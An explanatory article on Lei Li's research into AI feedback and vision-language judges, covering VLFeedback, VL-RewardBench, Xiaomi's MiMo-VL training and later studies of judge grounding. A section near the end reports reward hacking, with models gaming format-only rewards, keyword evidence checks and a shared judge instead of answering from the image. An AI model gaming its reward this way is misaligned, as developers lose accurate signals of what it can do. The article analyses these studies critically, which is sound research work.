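# Lei Li on AI feedback and the reliability of vision-language reward models

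## Who Lei Li is and what the argument says

Lei Li is a doctoral researcher in computer science at the University of Hong Kong who works on vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. Developers train these models partly on preferences, which are collected by having someone compare two answers to a question about an image and mark the better one. In joint papers since 2023, Li has argued that AI models can do most of this marking in place of people, which researchers call AI feedback. Li has also argued that the models doing the marking often misjudge what an image shows.

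Li's CV lists a bachelor's degree from Xidian University and a master's in computational linguistics from Peking University. From July 2023 to December 2024, Li was a research intern at Reka AI, a company that builds multimodal models. In January 2025, Li joined the LLM Core Team at the electronics maker Xiaomi and later co-led development of its vision-language model MiMo-VL. The CV, whose latest entry dates from January 2026, gives the Xiaomi post as current. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6*, an October 2026 report on a later model family, lists a Lei Li among its core contributors. This is consistent with the CV, but the name is too common to confirm that it is the same person. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists this researcher as *Lei Li 0039*, along with about fifty other people called Lei Li, including one at Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute, and one survey has two authors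 with that name.

### The argument

Li and co-authors make their case in research papers, conference slides and a project page, not in essays on AI risk. They use "alignment" narrowly, to mean making a model's answers match what people prefer and what the image shows.

1. Human preference labels for images cost too much to collect at the scale that training needs.
2. A strong vision-language model can supply them instead.
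3. That model's judgments fail on some visual questions, including simple ones.
4. Developers must therefore test judges, and improve them, before trusting their scores.

The argument is spread across several papers. In *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) argue for replacing human labels with AI labels. Their comparison table lists a cost of 50 cents a sample for an earlier set of human labels and 0.4 cents for their own, which came from OpenAI's model GPT-4V. The table implies a 125-fold saving, but the paper's text gives about 45-fold. They also checked the quality of the labels and found that GPT-4V agreed with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

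The doubts come mostly from a second paper. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, collected hard comparisons and found that judges go wrong most often on basic perception, such as whether an object is in the picture at all. The project page for *VLRewardBench* draws the practical conclusion with an exclamation mark: "Improving Visual Perception Capability of VL-GenRMs first!" (A VL-GenRM, or vision-language generative reward model, is a vision-language model that evaluates answers by writing text. "Judge" is the shorter word for it.)

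These two findings are compatible because they concern different samples. The agreement check used comparisons drawn at random, while the benchmark deliberately collects comparisons that models often get wrong, so a judge can do well on the first and badly on the second. An average agreement rate cannot show how much harm the hard cases do once their labels are used in training.

Human annotators checked only a sample of GPT-4V's labels in VLFeedback, but they verified every pair in the later VL-RewardBench. This is partly because a test needs a correct answer key, while training data can be useful even with some errors. But Li's own work still relies on people to establish when a judge is wrong.

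Li has not abandoned AI feedback. In slides on *VL-RewardBench* for the June 2025 session at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, Li and colleagues still describe human feedback as "costly and hard to scale". They end with a hopeful loop in which stronger vision-language models make better judges, better judges produce better data, and better data makes stronger models. The loop depends on keeping the judges' mistakes out of the data.

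### One photograph, two answers

In an invented example, a photograph shows a kitchen table with only two mugs on it. The question is "What is on the table?" Answer A is "Two mugs." Answer B is "Two mugs and a bowl of fruit, which give the kitchen a homely feel."

The bowl of fruit is a hallucination, a statement about the image that the image does not support. Answer A is better. The photograph, the question and the two answers, with A marked as the winner, form a preference pair. Li and co-authors write such a pair as $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the image together with the question, $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ is the losing one. The notation is the same whether a person or a model chose the winner.

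A reward model is any model whose scores developers use to train, select or rank answers. Some reward models output only a number, while others, called judges, write out an evaluation. In pointwise judging, the judge sees the photograph, the question and one answer, which it scores, say from 1 to 5. It then scores the other answer in a separate run. In pairwise judging, the judge sees both answers together and names the better one. Pointwise judging can end in a tie, with both kitchen answers scoring 4. Pairwise judging forces a comparison, but it also lets the order of the answers influence the choice. For VLFeedback, Li and colleagues used a method somewhere between the two. To save money, they put four answers into one GPT-4V prompt and asked for separate ratings of each.

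If the judge picks answer A, its verdict is correct, but that is not yet evidence that it used the photograph. A judge that favors short answers would also have picked A. Visual grounding means that an answer or a verdict depends on what the image shows, and a simple way to test for it is to change the image so that there is a real bowl of fruit on the table, while keeping the two answers the same. A grounded judge should now switch to B, because B describes the table more completely. A judge that relies on length, or on what kitchens usually contain, will still pick A.

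Judges can also improve answers without further training. In best-of-N selection, a model generates N answers to the same question and the judge keeps the one it rates highest. If the model writes eight answers about the kitchen table and only one leaves out the fruit, picking at random would select that answer one time in eight, while a perfect judge would always select it. A judge that rewards rich detail may never select it, which is worse than picking at random.

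### How a label becomes training

To train on preferences, developers need a link between scores and choices. The usual one is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that one answer beats another:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward, a number that measures how good answer $y$ is as a reply to $x$, and $\succ$ means "beats". The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If answer A has reward 2 and answer B has reward 1, the difference is 1 and A wins with probability 0.73. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters.

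The older recipe has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to many preference pairs, and then use reinforcement learning to push the vision-language model towards answers with high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which Li and co-authors use in VLFeedback, skips the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For the model that best solves the penalized problem, the reward must equal

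$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

(The appendix of VLFeedback prints this line without the first logarithm, evidently a slip.) The term $\rho^*(x,y)$ is a ratio: the probability that this best model gives to answer $y$, divided by the probability that a frozen copy of the model, kept as it was before training, gives to the same answer. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. $Z(x)$ is a normalizing term that is awkward to compute, but it depends only on the image and question, so it is the same for both answers and drops out of the difference. What remains goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, with $\rho_\theta$, the same ratio for the model in training, in place of $\rho^*$. The loss for one pair is then

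$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. Training lowers the average of $L$ over all pairs.

The kitchen example is easy to compute with $\beta = 0.5$. Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and both logarithms are 0. The sigmoid of 0 is one half, so the loss is 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of "Two mugs" and halves that of the answer with the fruit, the bracket becomes 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.693. Its sigmoid is two thirds, and the loss falls to 0.405.

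If the judge had instead marked the fruit answer as the winner, the same change in the model would raise the loss to 1.099, and training would work to undo it. The formula doesn't check the answers against the photograph. It also has the strongest effect on pairs that the model currently ranks against the label. At this point, the wrong label would affect the training update twice as strongly as the right one (a factor of two thirds rather than one third). Scattered mistakes can partly cancel out over many pairs, but if the judge keeps making the same mistake, the model learns it.

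VLFeedback contains a real pair of this kind. The question was whether an analog clock with a white frame hung on the wall. One answer said yes and gave its position, and the other said there was no clock. All the human annotators agreed that the clock was there. GPT-4V gave the wrong answer 5 out of 5 for helpfulness, ethical considerations and visual faithfulness. It gave the correct answer 5 for the first two but only 1 for visual faithfulness. Li and colleagues averaged the three ratings, so this one error of perception made the wrong answer win by 5 to 3.67. The pair is one of two examples they print in which every annotator disagreed with GPT-4V, so it shows how the failure happens but not how common it is. They also say GPT-4V may prefer long, inaccurate answers, a bias that would not cancel out.

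### Why later tests shuffle the answers

Li's interest in unreliable judges began with text. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (May 2023) found that a language model comparing two written answers often changes its verdict when their order is swapped. With ChatGPT as the judge, choosing the order of the answers could make Vicuna-13B, a small open model, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions.

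The paper offers three remedies. One is to have the judge write its evidence before its score, which Wang and colleagues repeated $k$ times to even out chance variation. Many evaluation prompts of the time put the verdict before the explanation. A language model produces text from left to right, so a verdict written first cannot draw on the explanation that follows.

Another remedy deals with position directly. The judge scores each answer $k$ times in the first slot and $k$ times in the second, and the final score is the average of all $2k$:

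$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(S_y^{\,i} + S_y^{\prime\, i}\right)$$

with $S_y$ for scores in the first position and $S'_y$ for scores in the second. If a judge adds a fixed bonus to whatever comes first, both answers collect the bonus equally often and it cancels.

The last method brings human annotators back only for the examples where they are most useful, those with the most mixed verdicts from the judge. It measures how much the verdicts vary across repetitions and orders using entropy, a standard measure of disorder. Entropy is zero when all six verdicts favor the same answer and highest when they split three to three.

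Li and colleagues cite that study in VL-RewardBench as their reason for randomizing answer order, though the models it tested are long out of date. Each judge compares every pair several times (five in the main results), with the order randomized each time, and the majority verdict counts. This corrects for position bias less well than averaging equally over both orders. If a judge ignores the kitchen photograph and always picks the first answer, balanced averaging produces a tie, which reveals the bias. With five random orders, the judge's majority verdict goes to whichever answer came first more often, so it scores 50% in the long run. Shuffling keeps such a judge from scoring well, but it turns the bias into noise instead of removing it.

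Researchers have also had to correct for biases other than order. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (October 2026) uses human preference labels to adjust judges' stated confidence, and warns that the correction may not protect groups missing from those labels. For images, shuffling and averaging can make a judge's verdict on the kitchen table consistent without making it correct, because a judge can consistently report fruit where there is none.

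## Training experiments: what AI feedback improved

The main evidence that AI labels can train a vision-language model comes from VLFeedback, a dataset that Li and colleagues labeled with GPT-4V. They first released the work in 2023, and the 2024 paper replaces that version. Training on these labels improved a model across a wide range of tests, but the gains on hallucination were smaller and less certain. Hallucination is also where a judge that misreads images would do the most damage.

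### How GPT-4V labeled the data

Li and colleagues started the dataset with 82,385 instructions (questions or requests about an image) from ten existing datasets. The instructions cover about 67,000 different images. Just over half come from two collections in which ChatGPT or GPT-4 wrote the questions from text descriptions of the images. The rest include instructions about medical images and pictures full of text, questions with misleading premises, and 2,127 red-teaming prompts designed to draw out biased or harmful answers.

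At least four models, picked at random from a pool of 12, answered each instruction. The pool contained GPT-4V itself and 11 open models, such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat. GPT-4V then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, visual faithfulness (whether the answer matches the image) and ethical considerations, and explained each rating in writing. Its own answers got the highest average rating, 4.70, and the best open model's got 3.95. GPT-4V was probably the strongest model in the pool, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may also favor answers like its own.

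They averaged each answer's three ratings and paired the answers to each instruction. Four answers make six pairs, so 82,385 instructions could produce about 494,000 pairs. The dataset has 399,400, presumably because they discarded ties.

Rating one answer on one aspect cost about $0.0003, so rating four answers on three aspects cost about $0.0036, which the paper rounds to $0.004 a sample. At the rounded price, rating the whole dataset cost about $330. Human labels would have cost about $41,000 at the price in the paper's table, or about $15,000 if the 45-fold saving in its text is right.

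To check GPT-4V's ratings, Li and colleagues asked human annotators to compare the answers in 200 randomly chosen pairs. GPT-4V agreed with the annotators 76% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 76% of the time. On 200 pairs from the red-teaming prompts, the figures were 71% and 69%. Samples of this size have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so GPT-4V's 2-point lead on the red-teaming prompts could easily be due to chance. Its true agreement rate could also be a few points lower than a human annotator's.

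Agreement rates can also be equal when the reasons for disagreement differ. Two people may disagree because one prefers short answers and the other prefers full ones, while GPT-4V may disagree with both because it missed a clock on the wall. If the 24% disagreement rate held for the whole dataset, a human annotator would dispute about 96,000 of GPT-4V's labels, but the agreement rate doesn't show how many of those labels come from misreading the image.

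### What training on the labels changed

Li and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the preference pairs, and named the result Silkie. They also tried simpler ways of using the same answers, to see whether the ratings added anything. In one run, they trained Qwen-VL-Chat to imitate GPT-4V's answers directly, without preference pairs. In two others, they kept DPO but replaced the ratings with a crude rule, treating either the longest answer or GPT-4V's answer as the preferred one.

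| Training | MME perception | MME cognition | MMHal-Bench | MM-Vet | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen-VL-Chat) | 1439.1 | 362.5 | 2.89 | 45.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| Imitating GPT-4V's answers | 1582.5 | 333.6 | 3.30 | 50.7 | 38.9 | 34.3 |
| DPO, longest answer wins | 1333.5 | 343.6 | 2.73 | 46.8 | 37.4 | 34.2 |
| DPO, GPT-4V's answer wins | 1210.0 | 248.6 | 2.76 | 45.9 | 37.7 | 32.8 |
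| DPO on GPT-4V's ratings (Silkie) | 1539.6 | 397.1 | 3.02 | 49.9 | 42.5 | 37.4 |

Higher scores are better in every column. MME consists of yes-or-no questions about what an image shows (perception) and about reasoning tasks such as arithmetic and code (cognition). MMHal-Bench measures hallucination, and MM-Vet tests a mix of skills. MathVista tests mathematical reasoning with images, and MMMU tests college-level reasoning with images.

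Silkie beat its starting model on all six measures, by about 7% on MME perception and 9.5% on MME cognition. The MME gains are the most convincing, because a script scores the yes-or-no answers. GPT-4 grades MMHal-Bench and MM-Vet, so any bias it shares with GPT-4V could inflate those scores. The labels also helped two models from another family, LLaVA-Next. Their MMHal-Bench scores rose from 2.98 to 3.31 and from 2.67 to 2.97, though both scored slightly lower on MMMU.

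Both crude rules made the model worse on five of the six measures. The rule that GPT-4V always wins did the most damage on MME, where the model gave detailed replies to yes-or-no questions. GPT-4V's ratings therefore contain useful information beyond an answer's length or author. The experiment shows that rewarding length alone is harmful, but GPT-4V's ratings could still contain a milder preference for length alongside the useful information. It therefore doesn't follow, as Li and colleagues suggest, that reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the task better) through long answers may not be common in vision-language models. Silkie's answers on MMHal-Bench did get longer, from an average of 22.3 words to 27.3.

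Training the model to imitate GPT-4V's answers reduced hallucination more than training it on GPT-4V's ratings did (3.30 against 3.02), and it also did better on MME perception and MM-Vet. The advantage of the ratings is that they improved every score, including the three reasoning scores that imitation lowered.

Training on the full dataset made no significant difference to safety, since red-teaming prompts make up less than 3% of the instructions. When Li and colleagues trained only on those prompts, the average score on RTVLM, a red-teaming benchmark, rose from 5.71 to 7.19 out of 10, with no loss on MME perception. More than half of the gain came from resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards), where the score rose from 2.14 to 5.31. However, GPT-4V both labeled the training answers and graded the test, and the training prompts came from another part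 of the same benchmark. The result shows that the model learned what GPT-4V considers safe, which may differ from what people consider safe.

### Where the labels helped less

Silkie's average score on MMHal-Bench rose by only 0.13. The benchmark has 96 questions, so the gain amounts to about 12 rating points in total, which a handful of better answers could produce.

Li and colleagues also compared AI labels with human ones, using RLHF-V, a set of 1,400 examples in which people corrected hallucinations. They trained Qwen-VL-Chat once on RLHF-V and once on 1,400 pairs from VLFeedback, each made up of the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers to a prompt. The human data reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench but lowered scores on MME cognition and MM-Vet. The AI labels improved scores on MME perception and MM-Vet and left hallucination about the same.

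The paper fairly concludes that AI labels bring broader improvements, but the human data worked better on hallucination. The comparison can't show why, because the datasets differ in more than who labeled them. RLHF-V, the human dataset, targets hallucination specifically, and its corrections identify exactly which words were wrong, while an overall rating doesn't. The small sample may also have held the AI labels back. In a separate experiment, scores on MME and MM-Vet barely changed until training used about 20% of VLFeedback, or some 16,000 instructions, and then kept rising. AI labels are cheap enough that needing more of them isn't much of an objection.

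A larger dataset would not remove a consistent bias, though, and the ratings contain signs of one. Helpfulness and visual faithfulness scores are supposed to measure different things, but their averages differ by less than 0.3 points for each of the 12 models. Li and colleagues suspect that an answer's apparent helpfulness influenced GPT-4V's judgment of whether it matched the image, although better models may simply do well on both.

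One of their examples shows how this could happen. Asked for the main objects in a photograph of a barn, one model wrote a long, rambling description of two cows. It wrongly called the picture black and white and mentioned ear tags, which the annotators considered a hallucination. Another model answered in one sentence that the photograph showed a cow and a calf in a barn. Every annotator preferred the short answer. GPT-4V identified the color error but still gave the long answer 3 for faithfulness and 4 for helpfulness, and it counted the ear tags in the answer's favor. It gave the short answer 1 for both, on the grounds that there was no calf.

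On MME, training helped most with reading text in images, recognizing artworks and reasoning about code, and less with basics such as color and position. Qwen-VL-Chat may already have been good at the basics, leaving less to gain. But the pattern also fits the doubts about the AI judge, since feedback from a judge that is unreliable on simple perception would do little to improve the model's perception.

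### Mixing AI feedback with rules at Xiaomi

MiMo-VL, which Li worked on next, uses AI feedback for only part of its training. Xiaomi's *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists Li among the core contributors but gives no individual roles, so it doesn't show who designed the rewards.

The last stage of training is reinforcement learning. Where a rule can check the answer, Xiaomi uses a rule. A program verifies solutions to mathematics problems, and counting questions have a known correct number. When the task is to locate an object, the model gives the coordinates of a box, and its reward depends on how well that box fits the correct one:

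$$\text{GIoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|} - \frac{|C| - |A\cup B|}{|C|}$$

Here $A$ is the model's box, $B$ is the correct box, $C$ is the smallest box that encloses both, and the bars denote area. The first fraction measures overlap. The second subtracts a penalty for empty space, so that a near miss scores better than a distant one. Suppose both boxes are 10 units square. If the model's box is 5 units too far to the right, the score is 1/3. If it is 20 units too far, the boxes don't touch and the score is −1/3. Xiaomi rescales all rewards to between 0 and 1.

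Models can game rules too, so Xiaomi removed visual reasoning problems that a model could solve without the image, since these would reward it for ignoring the image. Xiaomi also rewrote multiple-choice questions so that the model had to produce the answer itself, which makes lucky guesses less likely.

Xiaomi used AI feedback for open-ended requests such as "Describe this kitchen", because no simple rule can grade the answers. MiMo-VL and several other models answered each request, and a strong vision-language model, not named in Xiaomi's report, ranked the answers in pairs. Xiaomi then trained a reward model on these rankings with the Bradley-Terry formula. Xiaomi calls this "reinforcement learning from human feedback", although the rankings came from a model.

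Both kinds of reward feed into the same update. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and training compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If four answers to "How many mugs are there?" earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct answer gets an $A_i$ of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Because the calculation divides by the standard deviation, four descriptions of the kitchen with rewards of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 would get the same values. A reward model's slight preference for the description with the imaginary fruit would therefore affect training as strongly as a verified count does.

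Most scores improved after this stage. Accuracy rose from 87.0% to 90.4% on CountBench, a counting test, and from 85.7% to 89.6% on RefCOCO, which tests locating objects. But it fell from 53.1% to 43.3% on Video-MMMU, a video test. Xiaomi reports these results for the mixed training as a whole, so they don't show how much the AI feedback contributed. The model's rating in comparisons with other models rose by more than 22 points, but GPT-4o judged those comparisons.

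The tasks also interfered with one another, and Xiaomi found it difficult for joint training to match the results of training on each task separately. One likely reason is that reasoning tasks pushed the model towards longer chains of thought, while counting and locating objects pushed it towards shorter ones. Xiaomi also mentioned differences in task difficulty and the risk of reward hacking as possible causes, and was still investigating.

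### When models exploit the reward

Reinforcement learning tests a reward harder than DPO on a fixed dataset does, because the model keeps writing new answers and training reinforces whatever scores well. Models that take images commonly learn to guess from language. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they can often earn the reward without using the image, by giving the answer that the wording of the question makes likely. The remedies it covers include making the model write a description of the image that must pass a check, and requiring more overlap between bounding boxes as training goes on, so that a rough guess stops earning a reward. For video models, *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) links the formation and reversal of such shortcuts to the strength of the reward.

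Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurements in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They then used the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B to judge the answers and flag reward hacking.

One reward scored only the form of the answer and strongly favored refusals. With this reward, the smallest model's reward rose while the judged quality of its answers fell, and the judge flagged 42.6% of its answers as reward hacking. The largest model's hacking rate was lower, at 18.3%, but 54.9% of its answers were worse than before reinforcement learning. Checking answers against a reference cut the hacking rates to 25.5% for the smallest model and 11.9% for the largest.

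Yao and colleagues then added a reward for citing visual evidence and used a keyword check to verify the citations. Hacking increased by 2 to 3 percentage points at every model size. A keyword check doesn't show whether a model has looked at the image. In the kitchen example, an answer could earn the bonus by mentioning mugs and a table, even if it also invented the fruit. When a vision-language model checked the evidence instead, this time on questions about charts, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

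They conclude that visual evidence helps only when the verifier is reliable. This is plausible, but contrary to their claim, the experiment doesn't isolate the verifier, because the task also changed from safety questions to charts. In the chart runs, part of the training reward also came from Qwen3-VL-235B, their evaluation judge. If the same judge also measured the hacking rate, a model that had learned to exploit the judge's errors would have looked like an improvement.

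## Tests of judges: where they go wrong on images

GPT-4V's labels improved the models trained on them, but VLFeedback's small agreement check couldn't show which mistakes a judge makes about images. Li and colleagues built VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,250 preference pairs, to find those mistakes. A judge's score is the percentage of pairs in which it picks the better answer, so random guessing would score about 50%.

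### Collecting pairs that fool small models

Most of the pairs come from five existing preference datasets, including VLFeedback. Li and colleagues had four small models judge them: LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Each model judged every pair three times, with the answers in random order, and its majority verdict counted. Only the 3,785 pairs that all four models got wrong went on to the next step.

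Four models can all misjudge a pair because it is hard or because its label is wrong. Human annotators therefore removed pairs with wrong labels, two incorrect answers, differences only in style, or poor images. They kept 932 pairs, about a quarter. Of these, 749 concern hallucination and 183 involve general requests.

The other 318 pairs test reasoning, and Li and colleagues made them differently. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions from two existing tests, MMMU-Pro (college-level questions with images) and MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams). Li and colleagues paired answers of nearly equal length, GPT-4o drafted the preference labels, and people checked the labels against the known solutions. Li and colleagues did not filter these pairs to keep only those that small models failed on.

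They then tested 16 models as judges. The table shows the accuracy of six of them, in percent.

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Macro-average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 50.8 | 72.5 | 64.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 42.6 | 57.3 | 61.7 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1 | 32.8 | 58.0 | 43.0 |
| Pixtral-12B | 35.6 | 25.9 | 59.9 | 40.4 |
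| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.6 | 19.1 | 51.1 | 33.9 |

The macro-average gives each category equal weight. For GPT-4o it is

$$\frac{49.1 + 67.6 + 70.5}{3} = 62.4$$

Counting every pair equally gives GPT-4o 65.8% instead, because hallucination pairs make up 60% of the benchmark.

These models are now old, but their low scores are still informative. Qwen2-VL-72B scored well below chance on hallucination, so something about the wrong answers must lead it to choose them. The filter selects for pairs with such wrong answers. Qwen2-VL-7B was also one of the four filtering models, so it had already misjudged all 932 filtered pairs. Its scores of 31.6% and 19.1% mostly show how often its verdicts changed when it judged the same pairs again.

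Li and colleagues have a good case for filtering. On pairs drawn at random from the same sources, Gemini-1.5-Flash and Gemini-1.5-Pro both scored above 95%, with almost no gap between them, while on VL-RewardBench the gap was 7.9 points. Li and colleagues filtered with small models because a test built on the failures of the best current model would soon go out of date and would partly reflect that model's quirks. They expected that pairs misjudged by several small models would expose weaknesses that larger models share. The results support this, since Mistral's Pixtral-12B played no part in the filtering and still got three quarters of the hallucination pairs wrong.

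### Is perception the main weakness?

The claim that judges fail mainly at basic perception rests on a comparison of error types. Annotators tagged the error type in 895 of the filtered pairs. Of these, 531 had existence errors (about whether an object is in the image) and 184 had recognition errors (such as in reading text or identifying a scene). Li and colleagues report judges' error rates above 67% on these two types, against an average of 41.8% on reasoning.

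The comparison is unfair to perception, because only the perception pairs went through a filter that kept failures. The two Gemini models made errors on less than 5% of the random pairs, which come from the same general and hallucination datasets, but on 36% and 42% of the reasoning pairs. Some of the random pairs are probably very easy, since the wrong answers in one dataset are correct descriptions with mistakes added. Even so, these figures give no reason to think that perception is the bigger problem for a strong judge.

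The pattern is also weak among the best judges on the filtered pairs. Gemini-1.5-Pro did better on hallucination than on reasoning. The 67% error rate can't be GPT-4o's either. It would mean at least 479 mistakes on the 715 existence and recognition pairs, but GPT-4o's category scores imply only about 336 on all 932 filtered pairs.

Another problem is that the tags record what is wrong with the worse answer, not why the judge chose it. A judge that prefers the kitchen answer with the imaginary fruit may have misread the photograph, or it may have read it correctly and still favored the richer description. Better perception would help only in the first case, so the advice to improve perception first doesn't follow from the tags alone.

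*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) did not use this filter, and its results were different. It contains 5,211 pairs covering six areas. The three best judges (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) scored 86% to 87% on short questions about images, but only 68% to 69% on mathematics, 56% to 65% on code and 58% to 61% on recognizing hateful memes. The best overall accuracy was 72%, and most models did poorly on reasoning and safety.

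However, the same three judges scored only about 63% when choosing between two long answers, one correct and one with a serious error. Most of these answers were detailed image captions. A wrong short answer contains little besides the error, but in a long caption the judge has to find one false detail among many true ones. The amount of text to check may therefore matter as much as whether the task involves perception or reasoning.

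The safety scores in *Multimodal RewardBench* include a test of bias, with questions such as whether a person in a photograph is rich or poor, where the right answer is "unclear". According to *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), this test partly measures a preference about response length, at least for the reward models trained in that work.

### Predicting gains from best-of-8 selection

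A benchmark for judges is most useful if it predicts how well they work in practice. Li and colleagues tested this with best-of-N selection. Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B each wrote eight answers to every MMMU-Pro question, and six judges each chose the best one. When GPT-4o chose, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%.

Across the six judges, accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated with the gains at 0.946 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.914 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. With so few judges, the usual 95% confidence interval for the second figure is wide, from about 0.40 to 0.99. Both figures also come from the same six judges, so the second adds less evidence than a result from different judges would.

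MMMU-Pro also supplied some of the benchmark's reasoning pairs, which makes a high correlation less surprising. A model that can solve college-level questions will recognize correct solutions to them, and it will probably do well on most other tests too. The experiment suggests that VL-RewardBench can roughly rank judges for exam questions, but it doesn't show that higher-scoring judges would select answers with fewer hallucinations, even though most of the benchmark is about hallucinations.

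### Removing the image

If a judge relies on the image, removing the image should lower its accuracy. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tested this on six models. On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o scored 61.1% with the image and 57.9% without it. The largest gain from including the image was 4.0 points, for Llama-3.2-90B.

This gain may be small partly because of the filter, since VL-RewardBench contains pairs that four models got wrong when they had the image. But Zou and colleagues found gains below 3 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge, an earlier benchmark without this filter.

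The test compares a judge's accuracy with and without the image, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the image corrects 20 verdicts in 100 and makes 17 others wrong, accuracy rises by only 3 points even though 37 verdicts have changed. The conclusion that judges are nearly blind to images is therefore too strong.

Their explanation for the low accuracy is more convincing. They had GPT-4o decide, without seeing the image, which answer in each pair was more informative, meaning it offered more detail, context or explanation. They then measured each judge's accuracy separately for pairs where people preferred the more informative answer and pairs where people preferred the less informative one. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o scored 85.3% on the first group and 26.3% on the second. The gap was still 44.6 points when the two answers had similar lengths, so a preference for long answers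 can't explain all of it.

This helps to explain scores below 50% on hallucination, because invented details make an answer richer.

### Editing the image

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, changed what images show instead of removing them. They inserted one false visual claim into written reasoning about an image and tested nine judges on it. They then edited the image to make the claim true and left the text unchanged.

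Their first measure is the Verdict Grounding Score (VGS):

$$\text{VGS} = P(\text{verdict changes after the edit}) - P(\text{verdict changes after re-encoding})$$

Re-encoding saves the image again without changing its content, so subtracting this term removes verdict changes unrelated to the claim. The score is 0 for a judge that ignores the image and 1 for a perfectly grounded one.

The second measure, the grounded-error detection rate (GEDR), uses only the original image. The judge scores the correct reasoning and the version with the false claim, and GEDR is how often the correct version scores higher. A judge that doesn't use the image should succeed at most about half the time.

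A judge may have a low VGS because it ignores images in general or because it missed the particular edit. GEDR helps to separate these cases. Under Khanbayov and Kurban's assumptions, GEDR equals the share of original images in which the judge reads the relevant detail correctly, and the rate of verdict changes after the edit equals the corresponding share for edited images. Dividing the rate of verdict changes by GEDR estimates the share of edits a judge acts on, among those with a detail it can otherwise read. A judge that detects 80% of the false claims but changes its verdict after 43% of the edits would score 0.54.

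That was also the median across the nine judges on the two main datasets (204 items in total), so a typical judge acted on barely more than half of the edits it should have been able to read.

The most striking case is Llama-3.2-Vision on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, where it detected the false claim every time (a GEDR of 1.00) but had a VGS of 0.00. Someone who looked only at VGS would wrongly conclude that it ignored the image. But this result comes from 22 items, and Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge that on ScienceQA a judge's score can move without crossing the threshold that changes its verdict. The result also doesn't make Llama-3.2-Vision a good judge, because its GEDR averaged 0.48 across all four datasets, which implies about 0.31 on the other three.

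Khanbayov and Kurban also removed images or swapped them for unrelated ones. The four proprietary judges in this comparison changed their verdict 77% of the time when the image was blank, but only 57% when it was unrelated. Judges can therefore react strongly to a missing image without checking closely what an image shows.

Neither grounding measure predicted how well a judge chose among several answers. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked a visually wrong answer 11% of the time and Llama-3.2-Vision did so 71% of the time. VisualPRM-8B, a model trained to score reasoning, had the second-highest average VGS, at 0.57, but picked a wrong answer 42% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's VGS was only 0.20. The relationship between GEDR and wrong choices changed direction from one dataset to another. The comparison included eight judges, so it could have missed a real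 relationship.

### Failing to see and failing to use

The editing test does not show why a judge misses an edit. The judge may fail to perceive the change, or perceive it and still follow the text. If perception were the problem, larger edits should be easier to notice. Khanbayov and Kurban varied the size of edits to charts and found no clear effect for three of the four judges they tested.

Asking the judge the original question is a more direct check. Zou and colleagues give an example in which one answer names a park and claims the name is on a bench, while the other correctly says the image doesn't show the name. The model recognized that the name wasn't visible when it answered the question itself, but as a judge it chose the answer with the invented name.

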